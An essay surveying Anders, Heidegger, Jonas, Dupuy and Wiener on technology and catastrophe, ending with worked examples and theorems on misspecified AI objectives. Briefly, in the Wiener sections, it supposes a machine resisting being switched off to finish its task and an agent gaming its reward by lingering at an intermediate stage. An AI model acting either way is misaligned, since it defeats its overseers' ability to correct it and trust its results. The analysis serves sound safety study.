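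Anders thinks the strongest objection to his theory is that shame requires somebody who sees the fault, and machines have no eyes, so "shame" must be a mere metaphor. He answers with a long analysis of shame as a failure to identify with oneself. The ashamed person finds that he is this body, or did this deed, yet cannot accept that it is him. This analysis makes the word defensible, but it doesn't show how common the feeling is, and most people use a pocket calculator without feeling any shame.

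### The Promethean gap

Of Anders's ideas, the Promethean gap bears most directly on catastrophe. It is the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. Anders thinks that production has no obvious limit, while imagination, feeling and conscience lag behind it. People can build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture what it would do, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands to death without being able to weep for them or repent.

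Anders mentions an American bomber pilot who had helped to destroy cities without much thought. After the war the man tried to grasp what he had done, failed, and withdrew to a monastery. When he had been there a year, newspapers quoted him as saying "I still don't get it". Anders later exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, whose aircraft had supported the attack on Hiroshima. Christian Fuchs analyses their letters in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*.

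Two pilots are weak evidence for a claim about all of humanity, and the first might even count against it, since he was clearly trying to feel something. But the gap is a more definite idea than enframing. It implies that people's distress will not grow in proportion to the number of deaths they cause, which a psychologist could test. It also implies that people could try to remedy the problem by stretching their imagination. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* reports that Anders wanted new "spiritual exercises", modelled on those that Ignatius of Loyola devised for his own times. Anders was unsure how far imagination could be stretched. He describes human beings as having limited elasticity, and thinks they may already have built a world that is too much for them.

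On this account, a catastrophe can happen even when the bomb does what its makers built it to do and the people involved are as decent as anyone else. They don't grasp what they are doing, and Anders thinks no amount of goodwill can give them that understanding.

### General MacArthur and the electric brain

Anders illustrates Promethean shame with an event that he presents as history. At the beginning of the Korean War, he writes, General Douglas MacArthur proposed measures that could have set off a third world war. The men who took the decision out of his hands gave it to an "Electric Brain". They fed it data about the American and enemy economies, but only what they could express in numbers. Deaths and ruined countries could therefore enter the calculation only as profits or losses, and nobody asked the machine whether the war would be just. Within seconds it calculated that the war would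 be a *Verlustgeschäft*, a loss-making business.

The machine's answer was more humane than the general's plan, and Anders allows that it may have been lucky for all of humanity. He nevertheless calls the episode the most momentous defeat that humanity has ever inflicted on itself. He writes that humanity had never before sunk so low as to entrust to a thing "the verdict on its history, perhaps on its being or non-being". A "yes" would have been no more degrading than the "no", because the degradation lay in asking a thing and waiting for its answer. He adds that when the men consulted the machine, they disregarded people's competence to decide their own problems, as well as any problem that a machine could not calculate.

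Parts of the story are true. MacArthur wanted to widen the war, and *The Decision to Dismiss General MacArthur* (Simpson, 1966), a US Army War College essay, records that President Harry Truman dismissed him in April 1951 from four military posts, including the command of the United Nations forces in Korea. MacArthur afterwards joined Remington Rand, an office-machine company that also sold one of the first commercial computers. Anders suggests that he took the job to get revenge on machines, but labels that suggestion "Philosophy Fiction".

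Anders puts no such label on the electric brain. He calls it an open secret that MacArthur proposed the dangerous measures, and equally well known that others took the decision from him, but he gives no source for the machine's part in it. His version also leaves out Truman, although historians treat the affair as a quarrel between the president and the general. *The Tipping Point*, a Claremont Review of Books review of books by Arthur Herman and H.W. Brands, describes it as a clash between them over the course of the war. Some office in Washington may have run figures about Korea through a computer, but Anders offers no evidence that a machine made the decision, and what happened to MacArthur can be explained without one. The story has nevertheless survived in Political Theology, which retells it on Anders's authority alone, with no discussion of whether it happened, and omits the machine's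 veto.

Anders defends exaggeration as a method. He argues that some developments are invisible to the naked eye, so a writer has to enlarge them, as a microscope does. This is a fair defence of his remarks about photographs and film stars, which exaggerate a tendency that readers can check for themselves, but it doesn't justify the report of an event that may never have taken place.

The story is still useful as a parable because it separates how good a decision is from who makes it. Its force depends on Anders's detail that the men were ready beforehand to accept whatever the machine put out as the decision. They had thus delegated the authority to start a war, whereas a president who consults a computer but remains free to ignore it has delegated only some arithmetic.

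### Extinction, or a loss with everyone alive

Anders and Heidegger agree that the danger comes from technology that works, but they disagree about what it endangers. For Anders, the worst outcome is that everybody dies. According to the Hannah Arendt Center essay, he kept returning to three dates in August 1945: the bombing of Hiroshima on the 6th, the legal definition of crimes against humanity on the 8th, and the bombing of Nagasaki on the 9th. The longest argument about the bomb in his book concerns what Against the Current (2026), reviewing the English translation, calls "blindness to apocalypse". People know they could all be killed, but they carry on as if they did not know.

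Heidegger mentions the bomb mostly to argue that another danger is worse, or at least more fundamental. The danger he feared could arise in a peaceful, prosperous country without killing anyone. People would go on ordering, supplying and improving things, but it would no longer occur to them that a river could be anything except a resource.

Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether it would be permanent. Heidegger denies that enframing is an unalterable fate, so by his own account humanity has not yet permanently lost its prospects. Extinction would be permanent, so Anders has the simpler case for treating the danger as urgent. Hans Jonas, another former student of Heidegger's, later built an ethics on fears like Anders's. Heidegger could answer that a species that saved itself by managing everything, including itself, might have saved very little. But survivors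 could still change how they see the world, which seems a good reason to worry about the bomb first.

### Objections to Heidegger

Critics complain that Heidegger treats all technology as one thing, when a dialysis machine, a radar station and a death camp differ in ways that matter more than anything they share. The most damaging evidence against him is a lecture he gave in Bremen in 1949, in which he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. *The Question Concerning Technology* keeps the sentence about mechanised agriculture but omits the comparison.

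Heidegger has a reply in the essay, where he says that enframing is a way in which things appear, not a genus with turbines, radio transmitters and cyclotrons as its species. He can therefore accept any differences among machines. Iain Thomson defends him along these lines in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), reading technology as a historical way of understanding what there is that holds promise as well as danger.

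The reply makes Heidegger's own examples much less useful as evidence, because if enframing is not a property of any machine, no fact about a machine can count for or against it. The examples are also questionable. He says that the windmill differs from modern technology because it stores no energy, but medieval millers stored energy by damming streams to make millponds. Most of the power stations on the Rhine, by contrast, use the water as it flows past and store very little. He could answer that the real difference is in what the river means to people. That may be so, but he would have to study millers and engineers to show it, and he does not do that in the essay.

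Critics also complain that Heidegger offers no guidance. When the *Spiegel* interviewers pressed him repeatedly for some, he told them that philosophy could not directly change the state of the world. Thomson treats this reticence as a strength. The demand to act before it is too late is part of what Heidegger wants people to step back from, because they cannot recognise what they ought to think about while they are rushing to regain control. In a 1955 speech, Heidegger did recommend saying both yes and no to technical devices, which meant using them while staying free enough to let them go. An individual can try that with a telephone, but it is harder to see how a town council would apply it. Stepping back is also poor advice for anyone with little time.

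The most serious objection to Heidegger is political. According to The New York Review of Books, he was a dues-paying member of the Nazi party from 1933 to 1945. As rector of Freiburg University, he told students that the Führer alone was "German reality and its law". *Martin Heidegger e il suo celebre Spiegel-Gespräch* (Sola, 2025) examines the political ambiguities of his 1966 interview with Der Spiegel. In the interview, Heidegger claimed that National Socialism had moved towards an adequate relationship with technology, but that the people involved were too limited in their thinking. He also doubted that democracy was the right system for a technological age.

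Thomson replies that Heidegger consistently opposed the biological racism at the centre of Nazi doctrine and hoped, vainly and even megalomaniacally, to reshape the movement in his own philosophical image. This defends him only against the charge of biological racism, since he rejected the biology and still supported the regime. A better defence is that his analysis of technology can be used without accepting his politics. Anders, a Jew whom the Nazis had driven out, used large parts of it and reached none of Heidegger's political conclusions. Still, Heidegger's remark about gas chambers suggests that the analysis was also at fault. A theory that looks for what lies behind all technology can make mass murder look like one instance among others, which is a risk for anyone who borrows it.

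### A transformer seen through Heidegger

Shakeri's *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) applies Heidegger to machine learning in detail. Earlier critics in this tradition, notably Hubert Dreyfus, often doubted that the machines would work. Shakeri assumes that they do and asks what view of the world people put into practice by building them.

His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. To process a word, a transformer compares it with the other words in the text, gives each a score for relevance, and converts the scores *s* into weights *α* with a formula called softmax:

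α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The weights always add up to one. If two words score 2 and 1, they receive about 0.73 and 0.27, and raising one weight lowers the other. Shakeri sees a parallel with enframing, because the mechanism admits only what it can put on a common scale, and each word gets its place by meeting a demand for relevance. More refined techniques, such as those that estimate a model's uncertainty or correct its unfairness, "improve calculation without questioning the primacy of calculation itself".

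He presents this as an interpretation and does not claim that softmax literally is what Heidegger described. Even so, the parallel proves little, because the shares of a household budget also add up to one, and that does not show that the family sees its children as stock.

He makes a more substantial point about the assumptions in trained networks. Physicists could state Newton's laws, so other physicists could dispute them. A trained network also contains assumptions about what resembles what and what matters, but they emerge from the training, and nobody writes them down or can read them off the billions of numbers that result. When a company uses such a network to recommend films or news, these assumptions begin to change the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Someone who had never heard of Heidegger could accept this point and look for cases where it happens.

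Shakeri also argues that AI systems cannot question their own objectives, because nothing matters to them. A model may assign a probability of 60 per cent to one interpretation and 40 per cent to another, but in his view it cannot recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability. A chatbot can write a page of doubts about its instructions, so his claim must be that it does so without any stake in the outcome. That may be true, but it would be hard to find a test that could disprove it.

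His practical advice is modest. He wants data scientists to learn to recognise when calculation is the wrong approach to a problem, and people to regard AI as equipment, not as a defective person. The first gives Heidegger's critics some of the guidance they ask for, since a hospital could use it to decide which questions about a patient should never go to a model. The second fits poorly with the view of Heidegger, who told *Der Spiegel* that modern technology was not a tool.

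## Why fear should guide decisions about technology: Hans Jonas

Hans Jonas wanted an ethics that told people what to do about technology, which his teacher Heidegger had declined to provide. Jonas, who was Jewish, left Germany in 1933, telling friends he would return only as a soldier. He returned in 1945 with the Jewish Brigade of the British forces and learned that his mother had died in Auschwitz. Chernilo (2017) recounts in *Responsibility* that Jonas never forgave Heidegger's support for the Nazis, and asked what philosophy was worth if it left a great philosopher without basic moral judgement. Jonas criticised cybernetics, the new science of self-regulating machines, as early as 1953, two decades before his ethics of technology.

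In *Technology and Responsibility*, a 1972 talk published the next year, Jonas begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at human beings, who plough the earth year after year, while the earth stays "deathless" and "unwearied". Jonas argues that all earlier ethics rested on the assumption that people could harm one another but couldn't wear out the earth or exhaust the sea. Rules such as "love thy neighbor" therefore concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other, and nobody was blamed for the remote effects of a well-meant act.

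Jonas thought modern technology had changed this because its effects reach across the planet and far into the future. Many of the effects can't be undone. They also accumulate, so later generations have to act in a situation nobody has faced before. The exhaust from one car harms hardly anyone, but the exhaust from a billion cars can help to alter the climate for centuries, even though no driver intends it.

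Kant thought that people of good will could tell right from wrong without any science. Jonas replies that they now have a duty to know what their technology will do, but can't fully meet it because their power to predict lags behind their power to act. Part of the duty is therefore to admit their ignorance, which is a reason for restraint. This resembles Anders's Promethean gap, but Anders was mainly concerned with imagination and feeling. Jonas is concerned with knowledge, since even people who cared about every future victim might not know who the victims would be.

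### The duty that humanity continue

Jonas proposes a new imperative, which in one version requires people to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it to governments more than to individuals, whose private choices rarely have effects on that scale. Because human life must remain "genuine", the imperative forbids more than causing extinction. A government that kept its people docile with drugs would violate it even if nobody died.

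Kant's test is whether a person could consistently will that everybody act on the same principle. Jonas points out that a selfish generation can pass it, because people can want a good life now, even if that means no people later, without contradicting themselves. The duty to the future therefore needs a different justification.

Jonas looks for a basis for ethics in biology. Every organism works to stay alive, so, as Chernilo explains, its existence has value for that organism, whatever humans think of it. Jonas infers that having purposes is good in itself and that a world with purposes is better than one without. Only humans can take responsibility for other living things, so their first duty is to ensure that creatures capable of responsibility continue to exist.

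Someone could accept that a beetle tries to live and still deny that anybody ought to help it. Jonas partly concedes this. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, cites an endnote where Jonas calls his axiom "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", because it exploits a preference that people already have. The concession matters little in practice, since few people are indifferent to whether humanity survives. But it makes it harder for him to call the duty absolute, because people can weigh one preference against another.

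### Harm from technology used well

Jonas's 1982 essay *Technology as a Subject for Ethics* argues that technology has a threatening side even when people use it for proper and legitimate purposes, and that this side may win in the long run. With most abilities, we can easily distinguish proper use from abuse, as when a persuasive speaker tells the truth or lies. A speaker can also keep silent, whereas an industrial society comes to depend on using its powers constantly and on a large scale. *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia* (Oliveira, 2022) quotes a related remark from 1985 that power often brings about both good and harm without its holder wanting it to.

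Jonas applies the idea of technology working too well to a whole civilisation. Anders worried most about the bomb. Jonas, as Dinneen reports, thought that plain fear could probably prevent a nuclear war, and he worried more about a gradual catastrophe from rising production, consumption and population. These increases are successes by the standards of the farmers, engineers and doctors who bring them about.

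In the 1972 talk, Jonas uses the example of a treatment for ageing. If people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children, and eventually there would be nobody young and nobody seeing the world for the first time. Jonas admits to a bias here and says he isn't making a prediction. Still, doctors could produce this result by giving every patient what they asked for. Many readers would take the treatment anyway, which shows how much his warnings depend on his view of what a good human life includes.

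### The heuristics of fear

In 1972, Jonas doubted that fear could help with such dangers, because he thought it worked for consequences that would affect us soon but not for distant ones. He also wondered whether ethics was possible without a sense of the sacred. By the time of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), his main work on the subject, he had decided that people must teach themselves the fear they lack.

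Jonas calls his method the heuristics of fear, where a heuristic is a way of finding something out. People recognise evils more easily than goods, and hardly anyone praises health without having seen illness. So to learn what we value in human life, we should imagine losing it and notice what we recoil from. Jonas mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a suitable thought experiment. The novel doesn't have to be a prediction, because imagining a mere possibility is enough to show us what we care about.

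Jonas derives two duties from this. People must use the best available science to form an idea of the distant effects of their actions, and they must let that idea move them. Thomas Hobbes based his politics on the fear of violent death, which nobody has to learn. Jonas thinks that fearing for people in the twenty-third century takes deliberate effort, because their fate doesn't frighten anyone automatically.

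When the stakes are high enough, he adds, the worse forecast should count for more than the better one, even if both are equally well grounded. He compares new technology to shooting at a target, since there are many ways to miss and only one to hit. Evolution's mistakes are tolerable because its steps are tiny, but technology takes enormous steps that leave little time to correct mistakes. It also gathers momentum, so people choose the first step freely but are then forced to take the next ones. They risk losing the inheritance that enables them to judge good and bad at all, and Jonas thinks no gain could make up for that loss.

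The comparison with a target is weak because most misses do little harm. A failed drug, for example, usually just doesn't cure anyone. The argument from momentum is better, but its strength depends on the technology, since people have abandoned some inventions without much trouble. Jonas limits the rule to fears that have serious grounds and concern potentially apocalyptic dangers. The rule therefore doesn't forbid low-risk inventions such as bicycles, but he gives no measure of how serious the grounds must be.

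### Why expected value gives a different answer

The rule rests on a ban against gambling with humanity as a whole. In the English version that Dinneen quotes, neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever "be made a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas accepts, however, that nearly everything we do gambles with other people's interests. He even allows a statesman to risk a nation's existence to save it from destruction, though never for the sake of a more glorious future.

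The usual way to compare risky choices is by expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a project has a 99.9 per cent chance of a gain of 10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of *V*:

expected value = 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × V = 9.99 − 0.001V

This is positive whenever *V* is below 9,990. With a loss of 1,000, for example, it is 8.99, and the project should go ahead. Somebody who uses this method still has to choose a number when the loss is human extinction. If they choose a million, the expected value is −990.01, and they would reject the project, as Jonas would. But if engineers cut the risk to one in a billion, the same loss subtracts only 0.001, and they would approve it. Jonas refuses to give humanity's existence any finite *V*, so a lower probability of extinction would not change his mind while a serious risk remains.

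That refusal looks extreme if it means giving up a cure for malaria because of a one-in-a-billion danger. Jonas would presumably say that so slight a danger lacks serious grounds. But then he has a threshold after all, and somebody must decide where it lies. (Some estimates of the risk from advanced AI are far above 0.1 per cent.)

Repeated risks strengthen Jonas's argument, because they accumulate in a way he accused older ethics of ignoring. If a society accepts a thousand projects, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ending everything, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Expected value can account for this if *V* is large enough, but a committee that considers each project separately, with a 99.9 per cent chance of survival each time, may never consider the combined risk.

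### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Engineers may one day be able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that someone could use the same technology to steer a harmless asteroid towards us. Suppose, with invented figures, that building this technology carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and not building it carries a 0.3 per cent chance.

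If extinction is an infinite loss, both choices have an expected value of minus infinity, so we can't use expected value to choose between them. The ban seems to forbid both. Preferring the worse forecast doesn't help either, because in each case that forecast is extinction. Jonas also can't call doing nothing safe, since he himself says that omission is a kind of action.

A follower of Jonas could repair the rule by having people choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of survival, and consider other benefits only when the chances are equal. In this example, that means building the system. The repair keeps Jonas's refusal to trade survival for comfort, and it fits what he allows the statesman. But it requires people to compare two small and uncertain probabilities, and Jonas introduced his rule because such forecasts are unreliable. It also lets the builders of any dangerous technology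 argue that humanity will be worse off without it. These builders should have to show grounds as serious as those Jonas demands of the people who are afraid.

Survival might also require people to give up their freedom. Jonas complained in 1972 that "the unborn are powerless" in a representative government, and in 1979 he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny, or even a Platonic "noble lie", might be necessary to impose austerity. Critics such as Richard Wolin have therefore called him anti-democratic. Dinneen replies that these passages are an exercise in the heuristics of fear, meant to make readers change while they still have a choice. In *The Heuristics of Fear* (2015), Franzini Tibaldeo also reads them as provocation.

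This defence is generous, since one could excuse almost any alarming proposal as a warning. Jonas's principles give the defence some support, because a tyranny that destroyed people's capacity for responsibility would damage the "essence" that his ban protects. But he also wrote that humanity's existence comes first, which a tyrant could cite to justify his rule.

### When fear itself misleads

People often fear the wrong things. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads within a year as a result. Jonas grants that what people fear most need not be what most deserves fear. He wanted fear to be informed and deliberate, unlike panic, so Oliveira translates Jonas's word for fear into Portuguese as *temor*, which suggests respect for something great, rather than *medo*,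 the ordinary word for fright.

Deliberate fear can also go wrong, because people have to choose which dangers to imagine, and vivid ones are easier to imagine than dull ones. Audiences have learned from a century of films about robot revolts to fear a massacre, but hardly at all to fear the comfortable dependence that Butler described. Jonas's rule would help little here, since people can only use it to choose between forecasts they have already made.

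The French philosopher Gérard Lebrun went further and counted Jonas among the technophobes. Oliveira answers that Jonas wanted scientists and engineers to apply "voluntary brakes" themselves, and that he relied on technology to make the forecasts. Franzini Tibaldeo also notes that Jonas thought hope and daring should lead in some periods, but not in his own.

### Dupuy: treating the catastrophe as certain

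A successful warning can look foolish afterwards if the disaster is averted. Jonas wrote that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", and *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his protest that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks a warning can also fail before the event. If the prophet hopes to be wrong, listeners may conclude that the disaster is only one possibility among others and carry on as before.

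In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), Dupuy argues that people fail to act mainly because they don't believe what they already know. A catastrophe seems impossible until it happens. He thinks better forecasts won't fix this, and neither will giving more weight to the bad ones, as Jonas does. Dupuy's "enlightened doomsaying" asks people to treat the catastrophe as their fixed future and work out from there how to prevent it. He likes to retell a parable by Anders, in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the mourning may become false.

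It sounds contradictory to plan to prevent something one believes is certain. Dupuy answers with the example of nuclear deterrence, which he argues worked because nuclear war seemed fated to both sides, and the near misses kept that believable. The example makes the attitude easier to understand, but it doesn't remove the contradiction, because a war that never happened was not certain.

Dupuy explains better than Jonas why well-known dangers lead to so little action. His remedy could easily backfire, though, since people who are sure of disaster also have a reason to give up. It also doesn't help with the asteroid, where either choice could lead to catastrophe. Someone must first decide which catastrophe to treat as certain, and that requires the evidence about probabilities that Dupuy thought was irrelevant.

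## Machines that do exactly what they were told: Norbert Wiener

Jonas and Dupuy wrote much more about how people should respond to a forecast of disaster than about how a machine that was working properly would cause one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already described one way in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In his examples, the machine does what people told it to do, and the harm comes from the difference between what they said and what they wanted. Researchers now use the term misspecification for giving a machine an objective that differs from what its users want. This happened with the invented dam, whose gate held the ordered level and flooded the town.

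### A program that beat its programmer

Wiener begins by rejecting the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put into it. People who believe this tend to assume they can always step in and change what a machine does, and they dismiss Butler's prediction that machines would take control. Wiener replies that the machines Butler knew had only power, whereas those of 1960 also had some capacity for thinking and communication.

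His main evidence is a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote to play checkers (draughts). For each legal move, such a program measures features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces, their freedom to move and the squares they command. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and makes the move with the highest total. If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will beat it every time. Samuel's program also kept a record of past games and adjusted its weights to favour the kinds of position that had led to wins. After ten to twenty hours of this it could beat Samuel, who had written the rule for changing the weights but hadn't foreseen what they would become.

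The example proves less than it seems to. Wiener reports in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that Samuel was no expert at checkers and learned to beat his program again with a little instruction and practice. People can sometimes catch up with a machine that surprises them if they get another chance, although programs have since overtaken the world champions at checkers, chess and Go. Wiener worried most about cases where people would not get another chance.

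### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener accepts that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, given enough time. But the machine may finish its task before they understand it, and then their criticism, though correct, comes too late to be useful. He compares this to a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but hits it before the car can stop.

He also compares paralysis with locomotor ataxia. A paralysed patient can't move his legs. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he gets no sensation telling him where his legs are. People who have an off switch but don't know when to press it are like the second patient. Most discussion of keeping control of machines is about the switch, but Wiener's comparison shows that knowing when to use it is just as much a part of the problem.

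In the book, Wiener explains that people usually get what they want in stages, comparing each stage with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. The feedback, as he puts it, "goes through us". If engineers build the whole feedback loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to turn back. He writes that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

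This danger requires the machine's action to be hard to undo as well as fast. Wiener warns of action "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene. A pocket calculator is far faster than its user, but the user can still look at the answer before acting on it.

### Wishes granted to the letter

Wiener takes several of his illustrations from stories about magic. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a lazy boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water. The broom does this well, but when the tub overflows, the boy can't remember the words to stop it, and he nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to look up the words in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found them.

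Wiener concludes from W.W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" that magic gives people what they ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend", and he expects the same of automation. In the story, an English couple get three wishes from a dried paw and first ask for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then arrives to tell them that the machinery has killed their son, and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use the third wish to send it away.

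Wiener also gives an example without magic, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt because he has a huge stock of bottles he can't sell and learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He would have avoided this by walking through the warehouse once a week. A bad instruction ruins people only if nobody checks the results in time, so Wiener's argument requires both a wrong objective and late criticism.

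The example that frightened him most was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so programmers would have to use war games, as armies do with officers. If the rules for winning leave out something the country cares about, Wiener warns, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country. Anders thought it degrading to ask a machine about war, even when it gave the right answer. Wiener's more practical objection is that people will probably ask the wrong question. He argues that war games always lag behind real war, that nobody has experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, and that generals and missile makers are among those with the most to lose from a realistic estimate of the damage.

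Engineers of the time trusted "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump, for example, can empty itself when it breaks down instead of bursting. Wiener thinks failsafes are sensible for dangers that people already understand but of little use for dangers they don't, which "do not bear a label on their face". A failsafe also responds only to malfunction, so it wouldn't stop the bottle factory, which never malfunctions.

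### The clever slave and the torpedo

Wiener compares the owner of an intelligent machine to a slaveholder. He writes that slavery is both cruel and self-contradictory. The master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and who also obeys completely, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters.

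This argument mixes two claims. The first is that an intelligent servant will have aims of his own and pursue them. That was surely true of Greek slaves, who had homes and families to think about, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent machine would have aims of its own. The second is that a master who can't follow his servant's reasoning has to accept the servant's conclusions, and so stops deciding anything himself. This could happen even with a perfectly loyal servant, so the second claim applies to machines without any assumption about their aims.

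Complete obedience has its own dangers, as the story of the broom shows. In the book, Wiener describes "gadget worshipers", engineers and managers who like machines because they carry out orders without objection. But a subordinate who never objects also never warns his boss that an order is foolish or wrong.

Jonas had already argued that machines can't have aims. Cybernetics, as Hong describes it, treated a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target as essentially the same, because feedback explains both. When a human pilot steers the torpedo, Jonas argues, the purpose is the pilot's. If engineers then replace the pilot with a regulator that does the same steering, the purpose doesn't pass to the regulator or to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo is still carrying out the purpose of whoever launched it. Animals have purposes because they need things to stay alive,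 and Jonas denies that any arrangement of feedback loops amounts to a need.

Even if Jonas is right about all of this, the danger that Wiener describes remains, because it depends only on what the machine does. The torpedo would still sink a ship in its path, and the broom endangers the boy without wanting to drown anyone. Jonas's objection does weaken the comparison with slaves, at least where it relies on the slave's own aims. But even a machine without needs might act to avoid being switched off, simply because it could not otherwise finish its task. This is part of the thesis of instrumental convergence.

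### How a machine can help first and harm later

The stories leave out how much harm a wrong objective does, and when. A small calculation makes this clearer. Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of staff time a day to divide between operations, *x*, and aftercare, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Each extra hour of either does some good, but less than the hour before it. The true value of a day's work is

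V = √x + √y

The managers install a scheduling system and tell it to maximise *x*, because operations are easy to count. It starts from 20 hours of operations and gradually moves more staff to them. The last column of the table uses natural logarithms instead of square roots.

| Operations, x | Aftercare, y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
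| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 10.0 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | falls without limit |

At first the system does good. When *x* is 20, one more hour of operations adds about 0.11 to the true value, and the lost hour of aftercare subtracts about 0.06. The two effects are equal at 50. After that, each extra hour moved to operations does more harm than good, and by 80 the hospital has lost everything it gained. The system's own score rises steadily from 20 to 100, so a manager who watches only that score gets no warning. The early success also gives managers a reason to trust the system just before it begins to do damage.

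The size of the loss depends on the formula for the true value. With square roots, a hospital with no aftercare is still worth 10. With logarithms, its value falls without limit as aftercare approaches zero, which would suit a case where patients die without aftercare and no number of operations makes up for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. Their model has a number of things that people care about, and a limit on resources that forces trade-offs among them. The machine's objective mentions only some of those things and never changes, and the machine improves the world by that objective as far as it can go. The theorem has two conditions:

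1. For any level of value, the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good form a "compact" set. Roughly, this means that anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction will reach a state that is either impossible or bad.
2. At least one of the things the objective leaves out can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes the true value below any given level, no matter which things its designers mentioned. The hospital with square roots doesn't meet the second condition, because aftercare can't drop below zero hours, so its loss is limited.

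The first condition also rules out some cases. If the true value were *x* + *y*/2, an hour of operations would always be worth twice an hour of aftercare, and the system would raise the total from 60 to 100 without doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds if, among other things, people care less and less about each good as they get more of it, relative to the resources it takes to produce. Most things people want are like this, which is why the theorem is worrying. The assumption that the machine's objective never changes holds less often, since a hospital can sack its managers or reprogram its system.

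One of their remedies is to make the machine leave alone everything its objective doesn't mention, so that every gain by its own measure is a real gain. But designers would need to protect many things they may not have thought of, and in the hospital, where every hour is already in use, the system could then do nothing. The other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. The managers could tell the system to raise *x* and then stop it at 50. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, obstruct the revision, or change the world faster than people can react. The proof assumes this last condition, which is Wiener's point about speed.

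### Does greater ability make a wrong objective worse?

Wiener suggested that people had got away with badly stated aims only because they lacked the means to carry them out fully; "human impotence has hitherto shielded us", he wrote. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop a similar idea into a theorem about objectives that score only the outcome, such as a cure for cancer, and leave the method to the machine. In their model, catastrophe results from the machine's competence. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie harmlessly on the floor, but a highly capable robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective.

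They ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a fully capable machine can safely pursue it. In a simple version of their model, where every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), the answer is

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far the required average result, *v*, exceeds the average result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, *q*:

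D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

If *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, *D* is about 2.3 and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph from a phone, though the real requirement could be higher because the formula gives only a minimum. Marklund and colleagues arrive at impossible quantities because they think safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. For a program that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their frightening conclusion depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which is an assumption of the theorem.

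It also assumes that the machine can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. People's preferences are more predictable than that, since someone who knows that the people of Leeds dislike floods can guess that the people of York do too. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into clusters and the machine can generalise perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but how far machines can generalise about human wishes is an empirical question.

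A very small error in the objective can ruin the result. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine earns a large reward for reaching its goal, then must wait a long time before it can try again. The designers also give it a twentieth of that reward for each step it spends at a useful intermediate stage. With invented figures, a reward of 1,000 followed by a wait of 100 steps averages about 10 a step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 50 a step. The machine therefore scores best by stopping at that stage and staying there.

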